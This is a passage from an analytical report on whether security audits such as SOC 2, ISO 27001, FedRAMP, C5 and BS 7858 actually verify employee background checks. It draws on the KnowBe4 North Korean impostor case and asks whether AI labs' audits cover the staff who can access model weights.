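Both audits are good at establishing whether and when a check was done, because the record shows it. To test whether the result is accurate, an auditor needs a source outside the company's files, such as the university that awarded the degree. Kenyon's advice that companies should verify a candidate's documents independently comes closest to such a test, but an auditor who follows it only confirms that the company asked the university. A SOC 2 auditor could also object to a shallow check when judging the design of the control, though the criteria give little basis for this.

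An engineer might pass a light background check for a junior support job and get access to sensitive systems three years later. The check would predate her access, but nobody would have chosen it with that access in mind.

### Three hires with clean files

An engineer who grew up and worked in Brazil might join a company eight months after moving to California. If the company ordered its usual package, which searches American criminal records, the search would find nothing, as it would for almost anyone who had just arrived, and the vendor would report the check as clear. The audit file would show a clear check completed before her first day, and a SOC 2 auditor testing wording like CDCK's would note no exception. An ISO 27001 auditor could notice that Brazilian records weren't searched by comparing the countries on her CV with the list of searches, if the company hasn't redacted the list.

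If the company can't search Brazilian court records, it could phone her former employers and her university, and note on the file that it hadn't checked criminal records from before her move. She is no more suspicious than an American applicant. The danger is that the company believes it has checked her whole adult life when it has checked only eight months.

The second hire is a systems administrator whose check turns up a fraud conviction from four years ago. The manager who needs him hires him anyway. An auditor who sees only the word "complete" can't tell his file from those of the other hires.

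A manager who wants to hire someone despite a reported conviction may be right, because the conviction may be trivial or belong to someone else with the same name. Someone therefore has to decide what an adverse result means for a particular job, a step called adjudication. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. A company that adjudicates well records who decided, why, and whether it limited the person's access. It also gives the decision to someone other than the hiring manager, who is under daily pressure to fill the job and may never be affected by a bad hire.

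Under SOC 2, the manager's decision is an exception only if the company's control says who must decide. Under ISO 27001, it is a nonconformity if the company's procedure gave the decision to somebody else. Either auditor would first have to come across the case, and adverse results are uncommon. If 20 of a company's 1,000 hires had one, a random sample of 25 files would miss all 20 about 60 per cent of the time. To test adjudication, an auditor would do better to ask the vendor for a list of every result that didn't come back clear and sample from that, though neither standard requires it.

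The third hire passes a thorough check in 2020. In 2024 a foreign intelligence service offers him money. His file shows that the check was timely, accurate and complete, so a SOC 2 auditor testing a control on hiring has no reason to look at him again. An ISO 27001 auditor could ask whether the company had repeated the check. But a second search of criminal records would probably find nothing, because nobody has caught him. A credit check would be more likely to reveal a problem if debts had made him receptive to the offer.

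Even much more intrusive rechecks can fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, started selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. Repeating checks is still worthwhile, but a recent pass is weak evidence that a person is loyal.

### A stolen identity: KnowBe4

An applicant who uses a stolen identity defeats the check in a different way. The vendor searches the records of the identity's real, law-abiding owner and correctly finds no problems, but the result doesn't describe the person the company hired.

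Some people sell such identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, stole the identities of US citizens and sold them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 American companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. North Korea runs a large programme in which skilled programmers take remote jobs abroad under false names and send most of their pay to the government.

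The best-documented case is at KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff to recognise phishing and similar tricks. In 2024 it advertised for a principal software engineer to join its internal AI team. Stu Sjouwerman, the company's founder and then chief executive, described the hiring in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024). The successful applicant had four video interviews, and KnowBe4 checked his references and ran a background check, which came back clear.

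The checks did confirm that the name belonged to a real American citizen and that the person in the interviews matched the photograph on the application. The referees were very positive. Sjouwerman thinks the man very likely had worked at the places on his CV and done the work he described.

But he wasn't the citizen whose name he used. Sjouwerman (2024) explained in a later post, *North Korean IT Worker Threat*, that the identity document was valid except for the picture, which somebody had replaced with unusual skill. KnowBe4 had contacted the referees only by email. Grimes wrote in a KnowBe4 white paper, *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, that the background check at the time was "more focused on looking for any past criminal acts". The company may also have had grounds for doubt in its own files, because its incident summary called the background check inadequate and noted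 that the names used were not consistent. When the new employee gave an excuse for having his laptop sent to an address that wasn't on his application, KnowBe4 sent it there.

The address was a laptop farm, a home where a paid helper keeps company laptops running so that the worker abroad appears to be in the United States. On 15 July 2024, as soon as the laptop was switched on, someone tried to install password-stealing software on it. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert at 9:55 pm. When the security staff contacted the new employee, he blamed a problem with his router, then said he couldn't take a call and stopped replying. The security staff cut the laptop off from the network at about 10:20. New employees could use only email, chat, video calls and a training system, and KnowBe4 says he reached no customer data. This is the company's own account, but it shared its data with the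 FBI and the security firm Mandiant.

It is still unclear whether the identity's real owner agreed to its use. Sjouwerman and Grimes both call the identity stolen, but KnowBe4's security chief, Brian Jack, told TechRadar that the company didn't know. A cooperating owner would be much harder to detect, since he could answer a vendor's phone call or show his own face at an identity check.

### What KnowBe4's auditors reported

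KnowBe4 almost certainly held a clean SOC 2 report when it hired him. It announced its first Type 2 report in September 2018 and called the audit "rigorous" (KnowBe4, 2018). KnowBe4's *Type 2 SOC 3* (2024) covers the twelve months to 15 March 2024. A SOC 3 report is a shorter, public version of a SOC 2 report, and accountants normally produce both from the same audit work. The auditor gave an unqualified opinion on 25 March, less than four months before the laptop arrived. KnowBe4 gives the full SOC 2 report to customers on request.

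It also held an ISO 27001 certificate. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2026) dates the original certification to June 2021 and the recertification to 8 May 2024, about ten weeks before the incident. The current certificate covers the HR department, though an earlier version may have been worded differently.

The following year's audit covers the period in which KnowBe4 hired the impostor. In KnowBe4's *Type 2 SOC 3* (2025), management disclosed that a North Korean worker had "passed all implemented onboarding controls". It added that "all controls operated as intended" and that it did not consider the incident significant. The auditor again gave an unqualified opinion.

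Management's statement is probably true, which should worry customers. If KnowBe4's control was to run a background check on each new employee, the company followed it when it hired him. If the auditor's sample had included him, the auditor would have found a completed check with a clear result and had no exception to note. The SOC 3 report doesn't show whether the sample included him.

The auditor's opinion may well have been right too, since it covered KnowBe4's controls as a whole and, according to the company, no customer lost any data. But a customer would have been wrong to take the opinion as evidence that KnowBe4 knew who its employees were.

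In October 2024 Sjouwerman listed ten changes to the company's hiring process. Among other things:

- recruiters must speak to professional referees by phone
- recruiters look up whether an applicant's or referee's phone number is an internet number, which the North Korean workers often use
- KnowBe4 was moving to new providers for background checks and identity verification, with technology that detects forged documents and compares the photograph with the person's face
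- laptops go only to the address on the application, or to a nearby UPS store that checks the recipient's identity

Sjouwerman says the rule on laptops would have prevented the incident, though he warns that some impostors have already found ways around collecting equipment in person. The company decided against requiring in-person interviews for every job because it hires too many people remotely. Most of the changes make the screening results more likely to be accurate. But a SOC 2 auditor testing a control worded like METR's would see much the same thing before and after the changes, which is a completed check for each new employee.

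### How common such hires are

A series of US prosecutions gives some idea of the scale. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who hosted laptops in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison (Fortune, 2025). In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas by people who had helped North Korean workers, in some cases by lending them their own identities.

The most detailed figures come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026). Between 2021 and 2024, two men from New Jersey and their accomplices used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get workers hired at more than 100 companies, including many in the Fortune 500. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million. One of the employers was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered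 equipment. Over more than two months in 2024, somebody overseas accessed its files, including export-controlled technical data.

In May 2026 two more men received 18-month sentences for schemes that affected nearly 70 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. One ran a company that supplied "certified" IT workers to employers. An indictment reported in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) alleges that another group placed workers at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025. In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices.

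These figures can't be added together, because the same employer may appear in several cases. They also include only schemes that investigators found. Prosecutors don't say how many of the employers ran background checks or held a SOC 2 report, but large American companies generally run checks, so most of these employers probably did.

The FBI's October announcement, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), puts the number of workers in the thousands and warns that they now pay Americans to sit for job interviews, take drug tests and submit fingerprints. Fingerprints are usually the hardest part of an identity to fake, but if a helper with a clean record submits his own, even a fingerprint search will come back clear.

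Some of the workers never go through the employer's own hiring process. In The World's *How North Korean agents infiltrated the Canadian government as its workers* (2026), two journalists from the Canadian broadcaster CBC describe finding as many as four people they believe were North Koreans working for the government of British Columbia, some for as long as two years. The workers were contractors from a staffing firm, and when the journalists asked for information about them, the government first replied that it had no record of them. An auditor working from the government's list of employees would presumably have missed them too. The province declined to be interviewed, so the finding rests on the journalists' work.

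### How many insiders a check could have flagged

Older research suggests that most insiders (people who misuse access their employer gave them) had nothing in their past that would have stood out. *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of insiders sabotaging computer systems and found that 30 per cent of the insiders had previously been arrested.

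An employer's check would have flagged fewer than that, because many arrests don't lead to a conviction and may not appear in the results. An arrest is also a poor predictor of sabotage. By common estimates, around a third of American adults have a criminal record, often only an arrest, so a company that rejected all of them would turn away many honest people.

Screening at hiring also can't detect intentions that form later. The *CPNI Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, found that about three-quarters of the insiders it studied had acted on their own initiative, typically after seeing an opportunity at work. About 6 per cent had joined in order to abuse their access, so even a perfect test of applicants' intentions would have stopped only a small minority.

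Both studies probably understate the value of screening, though, because they could only examine people who had been hired, not those whom a check had kept out. The studies also predate the boom in remote work, which has made it much easier to get a job under somebody else's name. The North Korean workers deceived their employers from the start, so in principle a good enough identity check could have stopped nearly all of them before they were hired, except where the real owner of the identity was helping.

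Identity checks can do a lot to stop impostors, but criminal record searches do little to stop an ordinary employee who turns against the company later. The typical background check in an audit file may consist mostly of criminal record searches, as it did at KnowBe4.

### Checks as one layer among several

Security professionals would reply that a background check can't be expected to catch everyone, and that a company should also limit what each person can access and watch for unusual behaviour. The FBI gives similar advice, which it calls "identity in depth". It says that no single indicator reliably identifies these workers, and that companies need several controls throughout a person's employment.

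KnowBe4's hiring process failed, but its other layers of security worked. The impostor could reach very little, and KnowBe4 (2024) says its software blocked the malware before it ran. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors also look at access limits and monitoring, so a clean result offers some evidence about the layers that matter when screening fails. I find this reply convincing for most jobs at most companies. A company that gives a new employee only email and training videos risks little by being wrong about him for a week.

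The incident would have been much worse a few weeks later, when the new employee had finished his training and received whatever access a principal software engineer at KnowBe4 has. He was caught on his first evening because he did something crude that security software is built to detect. According to Grimes, most of these workers do the job they were hired for and collect the salary. Monitoring that looks for malware won't detect a competent engineer reading files he needs for his work, which may be how some of the contractors in British Columbia lasted two years.

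An AI lab can reduce the number of people who can copy its model weights and require a second person to approve each copy, but some people will still need access to do their jobs. These limits make screening less important for everyone else and more important for the few who still have access, since an impostor among them would already be past most of the other layers. KnowBe4 cut its new employee off in 25 minutes, which was quick enough because the laptop held nothing worth taking. An administrator of a lab's weight storage could do a great deal of damage in that time.

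## Whose screening the AI labs' audits cover

Several AI labs hold SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and those that state the scope of these audits list products they sell. Some of the people who can copy model weights are researchers who may never work on those products. A clean audit is evidence about their screening only if the auditor's list of new hires covered the whole company. It probably did, because companies usually have a single hiring process, but outsiders have no good way to confirm this.

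### OpenAI's list of audited products

OpenAI publishes a table of the products its audits cover. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight products for business customers and their status under SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a privacy extension of ISO 27001. Five are versions of ChatGPT for companies, education and healthcare. The others are the API Platform, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software; Codex, a coding assistant; and Presence, a service for running voice and chat agents. Two more rows cover versions for government customers.

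The table has no row for the systems OpenAI uses to train new models or do research, or for the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote the table for business customers, so these gaps don't show whether an auditor has ever examined its research systems.

A tick shows only that a product is in scope, not whether the auditor qualified the opinion or how many exceptions the report contains.

In mid-November 2026, the newest SOC 2 Type 2 report on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers can get its security documents, covered 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The previous one covered January to June 2025. Together they cover eighteen months of hiring without a gap, and neither population includes anyone who joined before 2025 or after June 2026. Both reports cover availability, confidentiality and privacy as well as security, which makes little difference to hiring.

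OpenAI has also publicly posted its ISO 27001 certificate. Its undated announcement lists three services (the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu), while the July table has ISO 27001 ticks for at least six products. OpenAI may have extended the scope after the announcement. The certificate is the best source for the exact scope.

### What the other labs hold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 on a support page about its commercial products, but gives no dates. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), issued on 9 April, states that the business version of Claude and Anthropic's API run in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A production environment is the computers that run the live service for customers, as opposed to those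 used for development and testing. The description reads like Anthropic's own text on a state form, so it is weaker evidence than the SOC 2 report itself.

ISO 42001 is a standard for managing AI systems responsibly, and its reference controls don't include screening. Anthropic obtained its ISO 42001 certificate from Schellman, the firm that audited CDCK. It is the only certificate on Anthropic's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register of audits and self-assessments (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025), and a hurried reader could mistake it for a security certificate.

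Google's audits cover its cloud business. Google Cloud (2026) lists the services covered by its ISO 27001 certificate and SOC reports in a table updated on 16 July. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* includes Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist and generative AI on Vertex AI, which let customers use Google's Gemini models. Google issues new SOC 3 reports once or twice a year, and its auditors are Ernst & Young and Coalfire.

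The remaining two labs' public statements are much shorter. xAI's *Security* (2026), a help page for users of its Grok API, contains the sentence "We are SOC 2 Type 2 compliant". In *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification*, the French lab Mistral AI says it has both. In these statements, neither company names the products or dates covered.

| Lab | Audits it lists | Products it names | Dates it gives |
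| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 | Eight business products | SOC 2: July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types 1 and 2, ISO 27001 | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | None |
| Google | SOC 2 Type 2, SOC 3, ISO 27001 | Cloud services, some of them built on Gemini | Service list of July 2026 |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | None | None |
| Mistral AI | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 | None | None |

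Meta isn't in the table, which doesn't mean that it holds nothing.

A company with a qualified SOC 2 opinion could still call itself "compliant" on a help page. Nothing suggests that xAI or Mistral did so, but a customer should read the auditor's opinion before relying on the word.

### The case that the audits miss the people who matter

A SOC 2 auditor examines the system behind a service, including the people who run it. At an AI lab, many of the people who handle model weights do other work, such as testing and modifying the copies of an unfinished model that the lab saves at intervals during training. These copies are stored on research computers, often for months before any customer can use the model, and a thief might well prefer them to the weights of a model already on sale. An auditor examining ChatGPT Enterprise has no obvious reason to ask who can log in to those computers, or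 whether everyone with access had a background check first.

The scope covers the weights in part. A lab has to run its model to answer customers' requests, so its production environment must also hold a copy of the weights, unless another company runs the model for it. The auditor should consider the engineers who look after that copy.

But SOC 2 also directs the auditor to the company's commitments to its customers, which are mostly about keeping the service running and the customers' data safe. The weights belong to the lab, so somebody could copy them without exposing any customer's data, and the lab might still have kept all its promises. An auditor could therefore conclude that the controls were good enough even if they did little to protect the weights.

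ISO 27001 is better in this respect because a company has to assess the risks to its own information as well as its customers', though only for information inside the scope. A lab that certifies only its API must consider the theft of weights from the servers behind it, but can leave its research systems out of the assessment.

### Why the auditor's sample may include researchers

An audit's scope matters much less for hiring than for computer access. A company can have different login rules for each system, but it usually has one HR department that applies one policy and uses one background-check vendor. Researchers and support engineers go through the same process, so a test of that process covers both.

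The published reports fit this view. METR's report covers a single system, the Production Inspect Action Platform, but its background check control is worded to cover the company's new employees and doesn't mention the platform. CDCK's sentence is equally general. KnowBe4's current ISO 27001 certificate includes the HR department, which suggests that the certifier treats hiring as a function of the whole company. OpenAI's definition of scope also allows a control that covers Codex to cover the research staff, since it counts a product as in scope "when it is covered by the controls assessed under that framework".

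Using a full list of the people who joined during the year also saves the company and the auditor time. HR software can export that list, whereas a list of only those who work on the audited products would take effort to put together and be easy to get wrong. The auditor would have trouble checking the shorter list, because payroll records cover the whole company and many employees work on more than one thing.

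This argument is convincing about the list of hires. It would be surprising if a lab of ordinary size kept its researchers off that list. But METR and CDCK are small, and a lab with thousands of staff in several countries has more reason to divide up its staff.

It is less convincing about the sample. Suppose a lab hired 1,000 people in a year, of whom 200 were researchers, and the auditor picked 25 at random. About five of the 25 would be researchers. Five clean files alone can't rule out that the lab skips the check for as many as 45 per cent of its researchers. If only 20 of the new hires could copy the weights of the lab's best models, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the sample would include none of them.

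So the evidence about the people whose screening matters most is nearly all indirect. A clean sample shows that the lab's normal process works, and a customer has to infer that the researchers went through it. That inference is weakest where a lab is most tempted to make exceptions, such as when it hires a famous researcher with a rival offer or takes on a whole team from another company in a week. Contractors may not be on the list the auditor samples from.

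A company-wide control also has to suit everyone, so the check in a researcher's file may be the one HR chose for the sales staff. If the lab runs deeper checks on people with access to weights, its SOC 2 report may not mention those checks, because a separate control would only give the auditor one more thing to test.

### What in a report would settle the question

Anyone with the full SOC 2 report could settle much of this quickly. Management's description of the system has to cover the people who run it, along with the infrastructure, software, procedures and data. The useful parts are:

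- **The boundaries of the system.** If they include the training and research computers, or the storage that holds the weights, the auditor had reason to look at who can get into those as well. If the description ends at the production environment, only the hiring controls are likely to reach the researchers.
- **The section on people.** It may name the teams that support the service. A list made up of engineering, support and security suggests a narrow view of who counts, and a reference to the company's whole workforce suggests a wide one.
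- **The wording of the control.** "All new employees" includes a researcher. "Personnel supporting the in-scope services" probably doesn't. Either phrase would look fine to a reader who wasn't thinking about weights.
- **The legal entity.** Large labs employ people through several companies, often one per country. If the report covers only the American company, a researcher on the payroll of the British one may be outside it.
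- **The auditor's test.** The entry should describe the sample, and it might mention the list that the sample came from.

The last item is the most likely to lack useful detail, because a lab's auditor can be as brief as Schellman was about CDCK. A customer would then have to ask the lab whether the list included everyone hired during the period and how many people in the sample had access to model weights. The lab could answer both questions in a sentence without revealing anything about an individual.

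An ISO 27001 certificate describes its scope briefly, so it can only partly show whose screening the audit covered. If the scope is the company's entire operations, it includes the researchers. If the scope is a named service, the reader can't tell whether the certifier opened files from the whole company.

### What the labs tell the public about screening

AI labs' public statements about employee screening are scattered, and auditors have rarely tested them. OpenAI's page for business customers, *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, describes encryption, an on-call security team and regular outside audits of the company's infrastructure, but not how the company vets its staff.

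Anthropic's privacy notice for job applicants lists "background check information" among the data the company uses to assess applications. The notice applies to both employees and contractors. It covers recruitment in general rather than for one product, which supports the view that Anthropic has a single hiring process. But a privacy notice is meant to disclose which data a company may collect. This one isn't an audited statement, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to checking every applicant.

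A summary of Anthropic's voluntary commitments is easier to misread. Under the heading "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", Anthropic describes security measures designed for AI model development, then says that independent assessors evaluate "the effectiveness of our security controls" and that the results are available in its trust centre. It doesn't say that the assessors tested its defences against insiders in model development. The audits that Anthropic lists elsewhere are for its commercial products, so the assessors may have looked at a quite different set of controls.

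Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the part of its customer contract that covers personal data, requires everyone Mistral authorises to handle that data to be bound by a duty of confidentiality, but doesn't mention screening them first. For security measures, it refers to Mistral's trust centre. If background checks are listed there, Mistral has promised them to its customers, and a SOC 2 auditor should take that promise into account. Mistral may change the measures at any time, provided the changes don't materially reduce overall security.

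Some trust centres list the company's controls, often including background checks, with a tick beside each. Compliance software often generates these lists. The tick usually reflects the company's own monitoring rather than an auditor's finding, even if a SOC 2 badge appears next to it.

OpenAI and xAI have also filled in a standard security questionnaire from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It includes questions about whether a company has background verification policies for new employees, including contractors. The answers are self-assessments that no auditor checks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows that OpenAI last renewed its answers in June 2025, and the Alliance has since marked them as out of date. xAI's entry for Grok dates from January 2026, according to the Cloud Security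 Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026). A "yes" to the screening question would be only the company's own claim to have a policy, which is weaker evidence than a Type 2 report with a clean sample.

The public SOC 3 reports are the most promising place to look, because an auditor has signed them. Google has published such reports for years, including one for the year to October 2019 (Google, 2019). StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a page on a website that tracks companies' certifications, lists a public SOC 3 report on OpenAI's portal as of June 2026. A SOC 3 report can mention background checks in management's description of the system, but a reader can't tell whether the auditor examined any files to verify the statement.

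### What stays behind confidentiality agreements

The labs reserve the detailed evidence for customers. OpenAI shows its SOC 2 report only to customers with an account on its portal, xAI opens its trust centre to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic and Mistral invite readers to request copies. Mistral shares even the scope and dates of its ISO 27001 certificate only on request, according to *Mistral AI*, a profile in Europe Alternatives' directory of European software companies.

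The terms for reading OpenAI's report restrict what a reader can pass on. Anyone who accepts them can get the edition for January to June 2025 through Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report*, a page on the business software company's compliance website. Readers may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company. They may share it only with colleagues who need it for that purpose and have signed confidentiality agreements, and they need OpenAI's written consent to show it to almost anyone else. The terms also class the contents as trade secrets. A customer who found that the auditor had sampled only product staff could refuse to buy, but couldn't warn the public. A journalist or safety researcher who accepted the terms to write about the report would break them.

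Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full report could help an attacker. The few lines about hiring are much less sensitive, since an attacker could do little with the number of people hired, the number sampled or the wording of the control. METR and CDCK have published their wording with no obvious harm.

Companies rarely publish the Statement of Applicability either. OpenAI's portal lists a document called "ISO SoA", which is almost certainly its Statement. The document would show whether OpenAI applies A.6.1, but not which employees the certifier's auditors asked about.

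Some customers can also arrange their own audits. If the documents don't satisfy a customer, Mistral's contract lets it commission one on-site audit a year. The customer must pay for the audit and give 90 days' notice, and both sides choose the auditor. The findings may include only information relevant to that customer, and they become Mistral's confidential information. A customer could probably use this right to ask about the screening of staff who can read its data, but it would have a hard time arguing that the screening of researchers who train the next model is relevant to it.

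## Audits that look at what a check contained

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 let the company decide what a background check contains, but auditors can work to stricter rules, and some already do. Germany's catalogue for cloud services lists the facts an employer has to verify. A British standard for screening people such as security guards also sets out how to verify those facts and who must sign when a search turns up a problem. OpenAI holds an authorisation from a programme based on the US government's main catalogue, which is looser than one might expect.

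### The American control, PS-3

Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies use it for their own systems, and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, applies it to suppliers. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* gives the current text of the screening control, PS-3. An organisation must screen people before authorising their access to the system, and rescreen them under conditions and at intervals that it sets itself.

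PS-3 ties the check to access, whereas CDCK and METR tie theirs to hiring. PS-3 therefore covers contractors who need access but never appear on a list of new hires. PS-2 requires a risk rating for every position and screening criteria for the people who fill it, so an engineer who moves into a riskier job should have to meet that job's criteria. PS-7 requires outside suppliers to follow the organisation's personnel security rules, and requires the organisation to monitor whether they do.

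PS-3 doesn't name any specific checks. NIST's guidance, which Open Security Architecture reprints, gives only "background investigations and agency checks" as examples. FedRAMP's Moderate and High levels also require extra screening criteria for information that needs special protection, but the provider chooses the criteria.

Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of an earlier version of FedRAMP's requirements, sets fixed intervals for repeat checks. For example, people in the most sensitive public trust posts needed a new investigation in the fifth year, while most moderate-risk posts and all low-risk ones needed none. FedRAMP's current page sets no interval.

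Assessors work from a companion document, SP 800-53A, which breaks each control into points to establish and lists the evidence for each. They can examine records, interview staff and test processes. For the extra requirement on specially protected information, ATO Pathways lists the screening criteria and the records of the people screened among the evidence. An assessor who compared the two would notice if the criteria called for a search that nobody had run.

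NIST's assessment procedures for contractors' systems allow different degrees of rigour, depending on "depth and coverage attributes" that the customer defines. A customer could therefore ask an assessor to read every record and still follow NIST's method.

### OpenAI's FedRAMP authorisation

OpenAI lists FedRAMP Low and Moderate for two products, the government versions of ChatGPT and its API. PS-3 applies at both levels, but OpenAI took a newer route, so these listings don't establish that an assessor has examined its screening records.

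OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had reached Moderate through FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the control-by-control paperwork with automated evidence. FedRAMP classes the certification as a "20x Pilot". Providers on this route work towards Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service achieves. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025), the list for the pilot's second phase, lists PS-3 only as a "related control" under two indicators on access. One limits people's access to what they need, the other limits it to when they need it, and neither mentions background checks. The current wording, in FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026), treats PS-3 the same way.

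An assessor could still have looked at screening at OpenAI, since the control is listed as related material. But a provider could satisfy the wording of both indicators with good access management alone, so the authorisation is weak evidence about vetting.

The new route has one feature that would suit a test of screening. For each indicator, the provider must write down clear pass and fail criteria and the group it will test. FedRAMP's example is all employees with privileged access who belong to an administrators' group, a list that comes from access rights instead of HR. A provider could add "has a completed check of the required depth" to its pass criteria, but it doesn't have to. At the Moderate level, FedRAMP expects automated tests where it accepted written assurances at Low.

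On the older route, assessors examine PS-3 as a control in its own right. According to A-LIGN's *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, FedRAMP will stop taking new applications for that route on 11 June 2027, and existing certifications will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

### Germany's C5 catalogue

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, known by its German initials BSI, publishes a catalogue of criteria for cloud services called C5. Its criterion on screening is more specific than anything in SOC 2. myctrl.tools' *Verification of qualification and trustworthiness* reproduces the wording, which requires a cloud provider to verify the competence and integrity of its staff before they start. As far as local law permits, the provider must check:

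- the person's identity card
- the CV
- academic titles and degrees
- a police clearance certificate or, for some posts, a certificate of good conduct
- the risk that somebody could blackmail the person, according to The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) HR-01*, a compliance website's summary

The criterion covers both internal and external staff. An audit against it would have caught some of the shallow checks that pass a SOC 2 audit. A company that bought only an American criminal records search for the engineer from Brazil would have verified neither her CV nor her degree, and an auditor could point to the missing items. The auditor would have weaker grounds to object about the police certificate, since the list doesn't specify which country's police should issue it.

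Accountants carry out C5 audits. The first edition of BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)* names ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for assurance work outside financial statements. The profession that audits SOC 2 is therefore already willing to give opinions against a government's list of named checks.

C5 has the same scope problem as SOC 2. The criterion applies to people who help provide the service in the live environment and can access customers' data or the provider's systems. A researcher working on an unreleased model would usually not be covered.

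BSI published a new edition of C5 on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*. KPMG says assessment periods must follow it from 1 June 2027, although providers may adopt it earlier. The wording above is from the 2020 edition, which auditors may keep using until then. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that the new catalogue divides its criteria into sub-criteria and adds stricter optional ones. Customers should therefore check which edition a report follows and which of the optional criteria it includes.

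### The British screening standard

BS 7858 is a British code of practice for screening people who work in a secure environment. Its publisher, the British Standards Institution, is unrelated to the German BSI. BSI Group's *Screening of individuals working in a secure environment. Code of practice* covers people who protect data or property, including intellectual property, so an AI lab could adopt the standard as written. Some insurers require it. NPSA, the British government's protective security agency, says private employers and screening companies use it widely.

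The National Security Inspectorate audits British security companies against the screening standard BS 7858, and its *Publication of BS 7858:2019* (2019) quotes much of the standard. In the first of two screening steps, the candidate supplies five years of addresses, jobs and gaps, along with any convictions and court judgments for debt. The company checks original identity documents against the candidate in person and looks for signs of tampering. It also searches sanctions and fraud lists and public records of bankruptcy. Once it has confirmed at least the last three years of the candidate's history, the candidate may start work conditionally.

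In the second step, the company has 12 weeks to finish confirming five years of history in writing, with no unverified period longer than 31 days. Employers who need ten years of history get 16 weeks. Senior management can approve up to four more weeks if the company has evidence that it asked for the missing information, but not because it is short of screening staff. Someone whose screening remains incomplete should leave the sensitive work.

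Several requirements address what went wrong at KnowBe4, which hired a North Korean worker after emailing his referees. A company that phones a former employer must find the number independently, because a number from the candidate could belong to a friend. A reference by text or email counts only once the company has verified who sent it. The 2019 edition also dropped the requirement for a character reference, which NSI says "was open to abuse". Under these rules, KnowBe4's impostor would have had to bring his doctored document to someone who could physically examine it, or send a helper who resembled the picture.

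BS 7858 also produces evidence of decisions, which most audits lack. If the search finds court judgments above £10,000 or a bankruptcy, the candidate gets a chance to respond. A senior manager or another authorised person must then review the documents and sign to accept the risk, and an auditor can ask to see that signature.

The standard also covers directors, temporary staff, people who transfer into sensitive work, and cleaners or other support staff who can reach sensitive material. SOC 2 samples often miss these groups. A company that buys another must review the screening of the staff it takes on. A company that pays a vendor to do the screening must still review the finished file itself.

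BS 7858 also has weaknesses. It is a code of practice, worded as recommendations, although NSI audits firms against its clauses and requires applicants to fix any serious shortcoming before approval. NSI's account gives no interval for repeating checks on existing staff. Twelve weeks of conditional employment would be far too long at an AI lab if new hires had access to model weights during that time. A lab using the standard would do better to let them start on other work and withhold that access until the second step is complete.

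The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Checks it names | Repeat checks | Contractors | What the assessor examines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 | None | Only if the company's control includes them | Only if the control covers them | Usually a record that a check took place |
| ISO 27001 | None; the list in ISO 27002 is advice | Required, with no interval | Covered | The screening procedure and some files |
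| PS-3 | None | Company sets the conditions | Covered through PS-7 | Policy, procedures and records of people screened |
| C5 (2020) | Identity, CV, degrees, police clearance or good conduct, exposure to blackmail | Not in this criterion | Covered if they help to run the live service | The provider's controls against the named items |
| BS 7858 | Identity, address, five-year history, watchlists, public records, criminal record | No interval in NSI's account | Temporary and ancillary staff covered | The screening file, including confirmations and signatures |

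### Two ways to ask more of an accountant

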